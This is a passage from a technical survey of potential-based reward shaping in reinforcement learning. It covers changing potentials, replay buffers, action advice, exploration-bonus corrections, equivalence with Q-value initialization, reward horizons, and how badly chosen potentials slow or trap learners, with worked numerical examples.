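Φₖ is the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the one when it arrives in s'. On the next step, the shaping reward subtracts Φₖ₊₁(s'), the same value it just added, so the sum telescopes as before and totals −Φ₀(s₀) over an infinite run. The potentials must stay within fixed bounds, and in an episodic task the final potential must still be zero or otherwise independent of the agent's actions.

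An easy mistake is to compute both terms of a step with the same version of the potential, then update it before the next step. Suppose Φ(A) = 0, and Φ(B) is −20 when the agent enters B but −5 by the time it leaves. The shaping reward is 0.9 × (−20) = −18 when the agent enters B and only 5 when it leaves. Going through B is then worth −18 + 0.9 × (10 + 5) = −4.5, so exiting at once for 5 looks better. Devlin and Kudenko's pairing uses Φ(B) = −5 in both steps. The shaping reward for entering B is then 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and the total is −4.5 + 13.5 = 9, as in the real task.

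Experience replay makes this harder. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms store past transitions in a buffer and train on random samples from it. When the potential changes, the implementer has to choose which shaping reward an old transition should have. Suppose the agent collected its data when Φ(A) = 8 and Φ(B) = 9, and the potential has since changed to Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = −20. The table gives the rewards, including shaping, under three ways of handling the old data.

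| Shaping reward for old data | A to exit | A to B | B to exit | Total through B | Lead of B over exiting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as stored | −3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Both terms recomputed | 3 | −20 | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Only the arrival term recomputed | −3 | −26 | 1 | −25.1 | −22.1 |

If only the arrival term is recomputed, the two potentials no longer match. The sum then doesn't telescope, so the proof fails, and in this case the agent learns to take the wrong exit.

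Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives ordinary fixed shaping, which is safe as long as that potential doesn't change. Each revision of the potential creates a new shaped task. The optimal policy stays the same, but the correct action values, Q − Φ, change, so the critic has to adjust after every revision.

Keeping the stored rewards also causes problems once the buffer holds data from several versions of the potential, because the learner may use one version's estimate for entering B and another's for leaving it. Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential only occasionally and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time, which wastes data. The survey found no controlled study comparing the options. Algorithms that train only on fresh experience don't have to recompute old rewards, but their targets still change when the potential does.

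Published descriptions of methods sometimes omit these details. Bahrpeyma discusses a method that learns its potential from a vision-language model, and whose paper cites the 2012 theorem to support the guarantee it claims. The method recomputes stored rewards, but it is unclear from the description whether it recomputes one term or both, so Bahrpeyma leaves open whether the guarantee holds.

The theorem's guarantee is also less clear when the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on the weights of its value network. If the potential follows a fixed schedule, adding time to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP with a fixed potential again. A potential based on visit counts can work the same way if the state includes the counts. For a potential based on network weights, the state would have to include the weights. The agent's actions determine its data, the data change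 the weights, and the weights change later rewards.

One can define this enlarged process, but Bahrpeyma points out that a result about optimal behaviour in it does not imply the same result for the original task. The shaping reward still telescopes along any single run, so an agent still gains nothing by going in circles. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a learner will settle on a good policy when its rewards depend on its own changing estimates.

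### Potentials over actions

People often give advice about actions: brake before the bend, or push the cart in the direction the pole is leaning. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended the potential to cover actions as well as states. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, describe the main version, called look-ahead advice:

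F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes next. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. The shaping rewards from that point on telescope to −Φ(s, a). Therefore

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

This resembles the earlier result, except that the number subtracted now differs between actions in the same state, so it can change which action has the highest value. Suppose an adviser correctly recommends going to B in the two-exit task, and the designer sets Φ(A, go to B) = 6 and every other potential to 0. The real action values at A are 9 for going to B and 5 for exiting. Subtracting the potentials lowers the first to 3 and leaves the second at 5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value exits at once.

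To recover the optimal policy, the agent must choose the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Adding the potential back restores the original values of 9 and 5.

Adding the potential back is simple for an algorithm that compares action values, but harder for policy-gradient methods, which are common in continuous control. These methods adjust a policy network directly, making actions more likely if they led to high returns. Xiao and colleagues show that look-ahead advice biases these adjustments because the return after each action is off by Φ(s, a). Adding the missing potentials back to the complete return removes the bias but also cancels the advice, so training is the same as without shaping. Xiao and colleagues instead build the correction into an algorithm with a critic. They report faster learning in a small grid world and in mountain car, a task with continuous states and actions.

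A look-back version uses F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. When F is summed from the current step onwards, the only term left is for the previous action, which the agent can no longer change.

### A flawed way to use arbitrary advice

Even when the potential depends on actions as well as states, advice isn't always easy to express as one. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues give an example in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). An expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent then repeats it, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement.

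Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to be able to write down any reward, R†, and have a program find a potential that produces it. Their program learns Φ as a second value function, alongside the main one, using −R† as its reward. Once Φ has settled, the Bellman equation gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s', a')].

Rearranging gives R†(s, a) as the expected value of γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that shaping changes the action values only by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of learning. If Φ starts at zero, there would be nothing to add back, and the agent could choose the action with the highest shaped value.

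One test used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in the bottom right corner. The advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. With this reward added directly, the agent found a loop, as in the bicycle example, and did worse as training went on. With the learned potential, it learned much faster than without advice. In a pole-balancing task, the method also beat the other tested ways of using the same advice.

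Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the correction Φ₀(s, a) is right only for the first action of a run. At time t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. The agent has been learning Φ for t steps by then, so Φₜ is no longer zero. The agent therefore has to add back the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), each time it chooses an action.

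The converse from 1999 also gives reason to doubt the original claim. If the shaping reward matches R† on average, a converged agent is in effect training on R + R†, where R† could be any reward, including a bonus for riding in circles. No method can pass an arbitrary reward to the agent in full and still preserve the optimal policy in every task.

The original experiments couldn't reveal the problem because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2-by-2 grid in which the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method failed to find the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but the agent found it when they added the current potential back.

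The correction restored the guarantee, but the method no longer sped up learning. When Behboudian and colleagues gave it good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to steady positive advice pushing Φ further and further below zero. The potential the agent adds back is then more negative than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended actions. They proposed an alternative, PIES, which keeps the advice out of the reward and gradually reduces the advice's influence on the agent's choices to zero.

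### Exploration bonuses

In sparse-reward tasks, designers often give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. A popular method, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to predict the output of a second network whose random weights stay fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar states.

Exploration bonuses can change the optimal policy. An agent rewarded for encountering surprises may stop in front of a screen showing random images. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with random network distillation (RND) tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". The bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far, so a designer can't simply write it as a difference of potentials over states.

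*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called PBIM. It gives the agent the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all of it, adjusted so that the discounted total is zero. From any step t onwards, the total shaping reward still to come depends only on bonuses the agent has already received, which its next action can't change. This requires that no bonus depend on later actions. RND meets that condition, but most "empowerment" bonuses, which measure how much the agent's future actions can affect the world, do not.

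In two small environments, PBIM kept the agent from settling on a poor policy and sometimes sped up training. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the delay before the bonuses are subtracted is deliberate. The bonuses have no value in the long run, but they guide the agent until it learns this.

The delay is also the method's weakness, because the final penalty grows with the length of the episode. To cancel a bonus of 1 from the first step of an episode with N steps, the program has to subtract 1/γᴺ⁻¹ at the end. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, that is about 23,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can be very long. The agent never scored a point, which they attribute to the size of this penalty.

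A generalisation called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. The program must subtract every bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent has received it. In the simplest version it waits D steps:

F'ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ,

with any bonuses still outstanding taken back at the end of the episode. If D is zero, the bonus disappears at once; if D is as long as the episode, the result is PBIM. On Montezuma's Revenge, short delays worked best, and Forbes and colleagues chose D = 1. The formula is then the same as look-back advice with the bonus itself as the potential. Even so, the agents scored significantly lower than agents trained on uncorrected RND. The guarantee held in theory, but the correction removed too much of the guidance that made the bonus useful.

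**Correcting only when necessary.** Forbes and colleagues then proposed ADOPS, which changes the bonus only when it would reverse a choice. It uses separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. Write V_E and Q_E for the task values and V_I for the value of future bonuses, all under the current policy. The program adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F:

- If the action is worse than the policy's average on the task (Q_E < V_E), then F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − F − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number.
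- Otherwise, F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − F).

Suppose an action earns 2 less than average from the task but 3 more than average from bonuses, counting future ones. Its total is 1 above average, so ADOPS reduces the bonus by slightly more than 1. If the action earned only 1.5 more from bonuses, ADOPS would not change the bonus. Likewise, the penalty for entering B in the two-exit task was safe as long as it stayed below 4. ADOPS uses estimates to enforce such limits, so it allows bonuses that no difference of potentials could produce.

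ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows bonuses to depend on later actions. But its proof assumes that the values are accurate and that training never settles on an "unstable" policy, roughly one that changing the action in a single state would improve. Forbes and colleagues consider this reasonable for any competent learner, though it is less reasonable for one that has stopped exploring.

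The critics are also unreliable early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a variant that starts with the uncorrected bonus and gradually adds the correction. This variant scored significantly higher than RND alone over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). The basic version also scored higher than RND on average, but they report no significant difference. These results all come from a single game.

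Bahrpeyma describes a broader approach by Lidayan and colleagues (2025), in which the state includes what the agent has learned so far. The potential φ is a function of the whole history h, and the shaping reward is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). Lidayan and colleagues prove two results, each preserving only part of the original guarantee.

One guarantee applies when the goal is to find the best learning algorithm for a range of possible tasks, given prior beliefs about which tasks are likely. Shaping preserves the best algorithm if and only if it is potential-based. This guarantee does not cover which policy is best in a single task.

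The other result applies to ordinary training on one task. If the potential never decreases during training and stays below some limit, the agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal. The number of different rooms the agent has ever entered is one such potential. It doesn't return to zero when an episode ends, so the leftover term that Grześ identified remains and can distort the policy early on. But because the potential never decreases and has a limit, it must level off. Once few new rooms remain, the agent can gain almost nothing from the potential by changing what it does.

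## If the best policy stays the same, what does shaping change?

Shaping changes which actions the agent tries early in training, and therefore how long it takes to find a good policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that policy invariance concerns the fixed point of learning, not the rate of convergence, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Bahrpeyma likewise treats the invariance theorems as results about safety, not as evidence that shaping helps.

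For the simplest kind of learner, the effect of shaping is known exactly. It is the same as starting with different value estimates.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ, where δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

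*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that each update a table of Q-values. One receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward and starts from some table Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the task reward but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ is the potential function used for shaping. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout training.

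The proof is by induction. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in an entry so far. Before the first step, Δ is zero everywhere for both learners. Now suppose that after some number of steps they still agree on every Δ. On the next step, the shaped learner's error is

δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a).

The unshaped learner has no shaping reward, but each of its entries contains an extra Φ:

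δ = r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Because Φ(s') is the same for every action a', we can take it outside the maximum, where it becomes γΦ(s'). The two errors are then identical. Both learners change the same entry by the same αδ, so every Δ is still the same for both, and the same argument applies to the next step.

The two-exit task with the bad potential, Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = −20, is a numerical example of this. It uses γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and Q₀ = 0.

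| Experience | Error δ for both learners | Shaped learner's entry | Unshaped learner's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −20 | 0 → −10 | 2 → −8 |
| B to exit | 30 | 0 → 15 | −20 → −5 |
| A to exit | 3 | 0 → 1.5 | 2 → 3.5 |

Both learners now estimate that exiting from A is worth 11.5 more than going to B, although going to B is really worth 4 more. They will correct this only if they keep going back to B.

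Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting table, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α at a suitable rate. The potential sets where this learner starts, so the potential's effect disappears with enough experience and the optimal policy stays the same.

### Which exploration rules keep the two learners identical?

The induction assumes that both learners have the same experiences, but a learner's experiences depend on the actions it chooses. Wiewiora's second theorem shows that if the rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between action values within a state, both learners choose each action with the same probability.

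Most common rules have this property. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value, and adding Φ(s) to the value of every action in the state doesn't change which action that is. An ε-greedy agent does the same except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it acts at random. A Boltzmann agent chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ sets the amount of randomness. Adding Φ(s) multiplies every term by the same e^(Φ(s)/τ), which cancels. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their values would not have this property. With values of 1 and 3, it would pick the second action 75% of the time, but only 54% of the time if 10 were added to both.

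The result also holds for Sarsa and similar algorithms, and for versions that update several recent steps at once. Wiewiora concludes that anyone storing values in a table should initialize it with the potential and leave the rewards unchanged. This works only if the potential is fixed. Devlin and Kudenko, whose 2012 theorem covers potentials that change during training, showed that no simple change to the starting values reproduces the effect of a changing potential.

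### Why neural networks are different

A neural network has no table entries to fill in, and its first outputs come from random weights. A designer could pretrain the network to output Φ, but its weights would then differ from those of a randomly initialized network that receives the shaping reward. The same error would therefore change the two networks differently.

The starting values in a network also don't stay in place. A table entry keeps its value until the agent visits that state and tries that action. In a network, every update can change the outputs for other states, including ones the agent has never seen, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A guess built into the initial weights may therefore be gone before the agent reaches the states where it would have helped. Shaping, by contrast,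 adds a reward to every transition throughout training.

An exact equivalence does survive if the potential stays outside the network. Suppose that the learner's value estimate is f(s, a) + Φ(s), where f is the network's output and Φ is fixed. Its error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max f(s', a') − f(s, a),

which is the error of a network f trained with shaping. Shaping a network thus amounts to adding Φ to its output and having it learn the remainder, Q − Φ. If Φ is close to the optimal values, the remainder is small and probably easy to learn. If Φ is jagged or far too large, the network has to learn to cancel it. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help an agent with a limited representation of the state, since the potential can be any function of the state, but left the analysis to future work. (In some policy-gradient methods, the potentials cancel out of the update altogether.)

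### The reward horizon

When several rewards produce the same optimal behaviour, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Littman and co-authors, 2022) recommends choosing one that makes the best action's lead over the others as large as possible and shortens the horizon the agent has to consider. Potential-based shaping leaves that lead unchanged, but it can shorten the horizon, which helps explain why a good potential saves so much time.

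Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, had already built a theory on this idea. Their reward horizon is the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. To define it, take any state that the optimal policy can visit and cut the task off H steps later. The task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold for all such states:

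1. The best plan for the shortened task starts with the action that is best in the full task.
2. The best plan's lead in average return isn't too small compared with the random variation in returns, so that a reasonable number of trials will reveal it.

In the five-cell corridor, an agent in s₁ is three moves from the only reward, so the horizon is 3. Shaping with Φ = V* reduces it to 1, because each action's shaped reward then equals its advantage. A bad potential may not shorten the horizon. In the two-exit task, the horizon is 2 with or without the bad potential, because in both cases the first reward the agent receives at A is higher for the wrong exit.

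Laud and DeJong then describe an algorithm, HORIZON_LEARN, that makes direct use of H. In a state it hasn't yet solved, it tries every possible plan of length H many times, keeps the one with the best average, and fixes that plan's first action for the state. It stops after enough episodes in a row have passed only through solved states. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy is close to optimal after a number of episodes that

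- grows exponentially with H,
- grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of states a near-optimal policy is likely to visit, and
- doesn't depend on the total number of states.

Shaping is so powerful in this theory because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 plans of length 1, 1,024 of length 5 and about a billion of length 15.

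The theorem applies to HORIZON_LEARN, which needs H in advance and which few people would use in practice. Laud and DeJong say the effect on conventional algorithms is hard to analyse, so they tested one. They used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration to train a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping reward that had worked well before and delayed it, giving the average over the last 5 or 15 actions instead of a reward after every action. The table shows when the walker first averaged at least 11 metres, over ten runs.

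| Shaping reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The order is as predicted, but the growth is far from exponential. Q-learning doesn't try every plan separately, so the bound is probably little help in predicting how fast its learning time grows. Averaging also blurs the feedback while delaying it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Laud later reported the same pattern in a gridworld with random transitions.

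### Ruling out parts of the task

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyse a different benefit. A good guess about state values lets the agent ignore parts of the environment. In the worst case, a general-purpose exploration method has to visit every state at least once, but an agent in the middle of a maze that knows roughly where the goal is can skip the half farther from the goal.

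Their shaping term is an estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value, not a reward of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). They build it into UCBVI, an existing algorithm that learns a model of the environment, plans with it, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The modified algorithm scales this exploration bonus by Ṽ, so that states with low estimates get less exploration. It also caps the value estimate of each state at βṼ(s), where β ≥ 1 is a margin for error.

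The algorithm uses the cap to rule out states. Suppose that the best return from a junction is 10, that Ṽ is 4 for the first state of the right-hand branch, and that the step into that state earns no reward. With β = 1.5, the cap on the branch is 6, which is below 10. Once the exploration bonus for entering the branch has shrunk enough, the algorithm stops visiting it and every state it can reach only through it. With β = 3, the cap is 12, which is above 10, so the estimate does not rule out any of these states.

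Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return lost during training compared with the optimal policy. For T episodes of length H, their bound has a main term proportional to

H × β × (largest Ṽ) × √(states not ruled out × actions × T),

ignoring a logarithm, and another term that grows only logarithmically with T. The comparable bound for unshaped UCBVI has H² in place of H × β × (largest Ṽ) and counts all states. Ruling out three quarters of the states therefore halves the main term.

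The proof assumes a table of states, episodes of fixed length, a known reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, and, most importantly, that the true optimal value is never above βṼ(s). Potential-based shaping doesn't need that last assumption. If the true value of the right-hand branch were 12, the cap of 6 would keep the algorithm out of it permanently, while an equally wrong potential would only delay a learner that kept exploring. Gupta and colleagues accept this risk to get a guarantee about learning speed, which the 1999 theorem doesn't offer.

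Their experiments used small mazes and made Ṽ by multiplying the true values by random factors, so the guidance was always fairly good. Using both changes worked best, and the cap generally helped more than the scaled bonus. The benefit was much larger when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end than when the corridor led only one way, which left little to rule out. Poor estimates did more harm in corridors, where few paths lead to the goal, than on an open grid. The algorithm can also choose β during training, which worked about as well as knowing β in advance, except when β was large.

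### Scale and offset

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-final state doesn't change the optimal policy or show which states are better, but it can greatly affect early learning.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and every nonterminal state has a potential of −10. An agent that stands still receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. With a potential of +10, it loses 0.1 per step. A new agent experiences these rewards before it has completed a full episode, over which they cancel.

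Wiewiora's equivalence means that a learner with Φ = −10 behaves as if all its estimates had started at −10. In a sparse-reward task, the first action it tries usually earns no reward, so the target is 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9. This raises the action's estimate above those of untried actions, and a greedy agent will repeat it. With Φ = +10, the target is 9.9, which lowers the estimate below those of untried actions, so the agent tries something new. Researchers call the first initialization pessimistic and the second optimistic.

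Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, starting values below the true ones can make the time needed to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and no randomness, that time grows only polynomially. A natural choice of potential, minus the distance to the goal, is negative everywhere, so it is pessimistic in a task whose only reward is 1 at the goal, where the true values are positive. In the 1999 grid experiment, each step gave a reward of −1, so the true values were negative too and a similar potential was about right.

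Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues note in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that learning speed depends on the scale of the potential as well as the heuristic behind it, and that finding a good scale takes extra training runs, which use up some of the time shaping was meant to save.

### Matching the potential to the learner

Müller and Kudenko work out what a potential has to satisfy if its rewards are to guide the agent correctly from the first update. Suppose that all estimates start at the same number, Q_init, and that an ordinary step has task reward r. The first update raises an action's value if r + F + γQ_init is greater than Q_init, that is, if r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init. The agent should come to prefer moves to a higher potential and no others. For two states with Φ(s') > Φ(s), this gives three conditions:

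- Moving up: r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init.
- Moving back down: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s') < (1 − γ)Q_init.
- Staying in place: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q_init.

The constant potential of −10 fails the third condition when Q_init and r are zero, since 0.1 is greater than 0.

Even a perfect potential can fail. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V*, which gives the best action a shaped reward of 0 and the others less. With starting values of −1 or 1, the agent hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. From 1, every action is a disappointment, and the agent has to try them all many times. From −1, a slightly bad action looks better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. A start of zero worked quickly but took a long time to become stable, because untried actions looked as good as the best ones. A start just below zero solved this. (Müller and Kudenko print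 the value as 0.01, but they call it pessimistic, and their argument needs −0.01.)

Rescaling the potential can't fix a mismatch in general, because the agent should also be glad to reach the goal and sorry to end the episode anywhere else. With starting values of zero, an ordinary reward of 0 and a goal reward of 1, that confines the potential to values between 0 and 1. Müller and Kudenko instead shift it, in every state except final ones:

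Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1).

This adds b to the reward for each step that doesn't end the episode. Choosing b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r removes the starting values and the step reward from the three conditions. The designer doesn't have to change the network's starting values, which would be difficult in deep reinforcement learning.

The cost comes at the end of the episode. If each step costs 1, γ is 0.95 and the estimates start at zero, then b = 1 and the shift is −20. Each step now earns 1 more, which cancels the cost, but the agent gets an extra 20 whenever an episode ends, at the goal or anywhere else. (Simply adding b to every reward would avoid this payment, but Müller and Kudenko note that it can change the optimal policy in tasks that end.)

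They tested the shift in four settings. They used Q-learning with a table for the grids and DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, for the other two tasks.

| Task | Reward per step | Potential, scaled to 0–1 | Shifts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a reward of 1 at the goal | 0 | Closeness to the goal | Only the predicted b |
| Grid with a cost per step | −1 | Closeness to the goal | Only the predicted b, and not in every run |
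| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright | +1 | How upright the pole is | b ≤ 0 |
| Mountain Car: build up speed to climb a hill | −1 | Speed | b = 0 and b = 1, with 1 the best |

In the first grid, the predicted b was −0.05, 0 or 0.05, depending on the starting values, and the other choices failed to reach the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. A difference of 0.05 per step therefore determined whether a perfect guide helped. In the second grid, runs with the correct shift either succeeded very quickly or failed. In the failed runs, the agent had received the large reward when time ran out in another cell, and it kept returning to that cell.

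The same danger exists in Cart Pole. With γ = 0.99, a positive b lowers every potential by 100b, so the agent gets an immediate reward of about 100b for dropping the pole. Agents trained with a positive b scored close to zero, while those with b ≤ 0 learned faster than agents without shaping and ended with better policies.

For the two DQN tasks, Müller and Kudenko corrected only for the step reward. The untrained networks' outputs mostly lay between −1 and 1, so correcting for them too would have changed b by at most 0.01. This suggests that the step reward is the more important part of the correction in deep reinforcement learning, at least when the network's outputs start near zero. However, both tasks are easy by current standards, and Müller and Kudenko say that in Cart Pole the sign of b mattered but its exact value made little difference.

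### Potentials that change in small steps

No shift fully solves the problem for a potential that varies smoothly. Suppose that the step reward and the starting values are zero and the potential is positive. A move that raises the potential by a small amount d earns γ(Φ(s) + d) − Φ(s), which is negative if

d < Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ.

The agent therefore loses reward for a small step in the right direction. If the potential is negative, the agent gains reward for a small step in the wrong direction. Müller and Kudenko credit this result to a 2009 paper by Grześ and Kudenko and conclude that a continuous potential can't, in general, give every move a shaping reward with the right sign.

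On a 25-by-25 grid where the goal is 48 moves from the start, a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 gains about 0.021 per move. With γ = 0.95, correct moves earn a negative shaping reward once the potential passes about 0.4, so they are penalized for more than half of the route.

In continuous control the moves can be much smaller. If the potential is minus the distance to the target and γ = 0.99, a robot arm 20 centimetres from its target earns a positive shaping reward for any movement away from it shorter than about 0.2 centimetres. Running the controller twice as often halves the length of each movement but does not change this limit unless the designer also raises γ.

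Müller and Kudenko's remedy is an exponential potential, e^Φ, where e can be any base above 1. The reward for a rise of d is then (γe^d − 1)e^Φ. Its sign no longer depends on the current potential, so the same threshold for d applies everywhere. With γ = 0.95 and a base of 32, which they used in all the experiments in the table, the threshold is about 0.015. The grid's steps of 0.021 exceed this, but steps below the threshold would still get the wrong sign.

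### Two potentials with opposite effects

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) report a case where shaping of this form made learning worse. Their method trains a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that takes over when the risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. A small state machine tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. In one grid experiment, they tried to speed up the backup policy's learning by adding γv(q') − v(q) to the cost it minimises, where v(q) is a number assigned to each state q of the machine.

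The experiments compared two choices of v. The first came from an automated method in earlier work, which gives higher numbers to states closer to a violation. The second was the number of steps needed to return to the machine's initial state. Learning became slightly unstable with the automated numbers and ended at a suboptimal policy, while with the return distance it was more stable and reached the optimum. The difference was greater for a simpler method, Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations. There, the automated numbers led to a policy that was safe but earned no reward, and the return distance improved both safety and reward.

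Goodall and Belardinelli introduce both versions as potential-based shaping and cite the 1999 guarantee, but that guarantee didn't ensure good learning. The evidence is one experiment on one grid, reported only as learning curves. The guarantee may not apply to the backup policy, which doesn't discount costs until a violation has happened, while the shaping formula uses γ throughout. This mismatch lowers the cost by (1 − γ)v for every step spent in a state with a high v, which rewards the backup policy for staying near a violation. But the return distance has the same mismatch and still helped, so the mismatch alone can't explain the harm. The two versions differ only in the numbers they assign to the machine's states.

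## How does a designer's bias enter the shaping signal, and why can learning settle too early?

A shaping reward contains its designer's beliefs about how to do a task, and some of those beliefs will be wrong. The effect of a wrong belief depends on which part of the reward it is in.

| Where the mistake is | Effect on the optimal policy | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| In a bonus that is not a difference of potentials | Can change it | The agent gets better at earning the bonus |
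| In the potential | None | The mistake fades, if the agent keeps exploring |
| In the task reward | It was wrong before any shaping | The agent gets better at the wrong task |

Using a difference of potentials prevents the shaping reward from changing the optimal policy. It doesn't make a bad potential helpful or correct errors in the task reward.

### Bonuses that change the objective

Reward shaping can reflect designers' beliefs about how to drive well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They judged that 13 used reward shaping and that another 2 arguably did. The designers rewarded the agent for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but there are exceptions.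 For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues examined 8 of the 13 papers closely, in most cases by writing to their authors. None of the 8 separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed policy invariance, and only two acknowledged shaping the reward. One of these, about a racing game, reported that the car didn't find the best line around the track, partly because it "will always try to remain in the track center", a behavior its reward encouraged.

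Training for longer wouldn't fix this, since a perfect learner would also stay near the centre. Knox and colleagues warn that such a bonus can look like a success because the agent learns faster, while the designer doesn't notice that the best policy under the new reward drives worse than the best policy under the old one. If the designers had used closeness to the centre as a potential, the agent would have lost reward on leaving the centre and regained it on returning, and the fastest line would have remained optimal.

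### A potential that leads into a dead end

A wrong potential causes problems during learning. For example, suppose an agent can move in four directions on a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Ng and colleagues used almost the same potential successfully in 1999, on a grid without obstacles. But if the grid has a corridor that leads towards the goal and ends at a wall, an agent at the end of the corridor has to take six steps away from the goal to reach a clear route to it.

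Suppose early training has taught the agent to prefer moving towards the goal everywhere in the corridor. It uses ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, so on a tenth of its steps it picks one of the four actions at random. While its estimates stay the same, it takes a step back with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. The probability of six steps back in a row is 0.025⁶, or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ (one in four billion).

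Including paths where the agent pauses or slips forward on its way out raises the probability to only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per attempt. Even with ten million attempts, it would have less than a 1% chance of escaping. An agent with no preference between the four actions would take the same six steps with probability (1/4)⁶, about one in 4,000, so the preference learned from the potential has made those steps a million times less likely.

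In a table, however, the estimates change. Moving towards the goal earns −1 + 1 = 0, and moving away earns −1 − 1 = −2. Pressing against a wall earns −1 because the potential doesn't change. Leaving the corridor therefore earns −12 in total, and the remaining steps to the goal earn 0. The agent earns −1 per step for as long as it stays. Each update lowers the estimates for the actions it keeps trying, until leaving has a higher estimate than staying.

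If a Q-learner starts at the end of the corridor with all its estimates at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and moves each estimate all the way to its target (α = 1), it gets out in fewer than 200 steps without any random exploration. Whether a bad potential traps an agent therefore depends less on how often the agent acts at random than on whether its updates make staying look worse.

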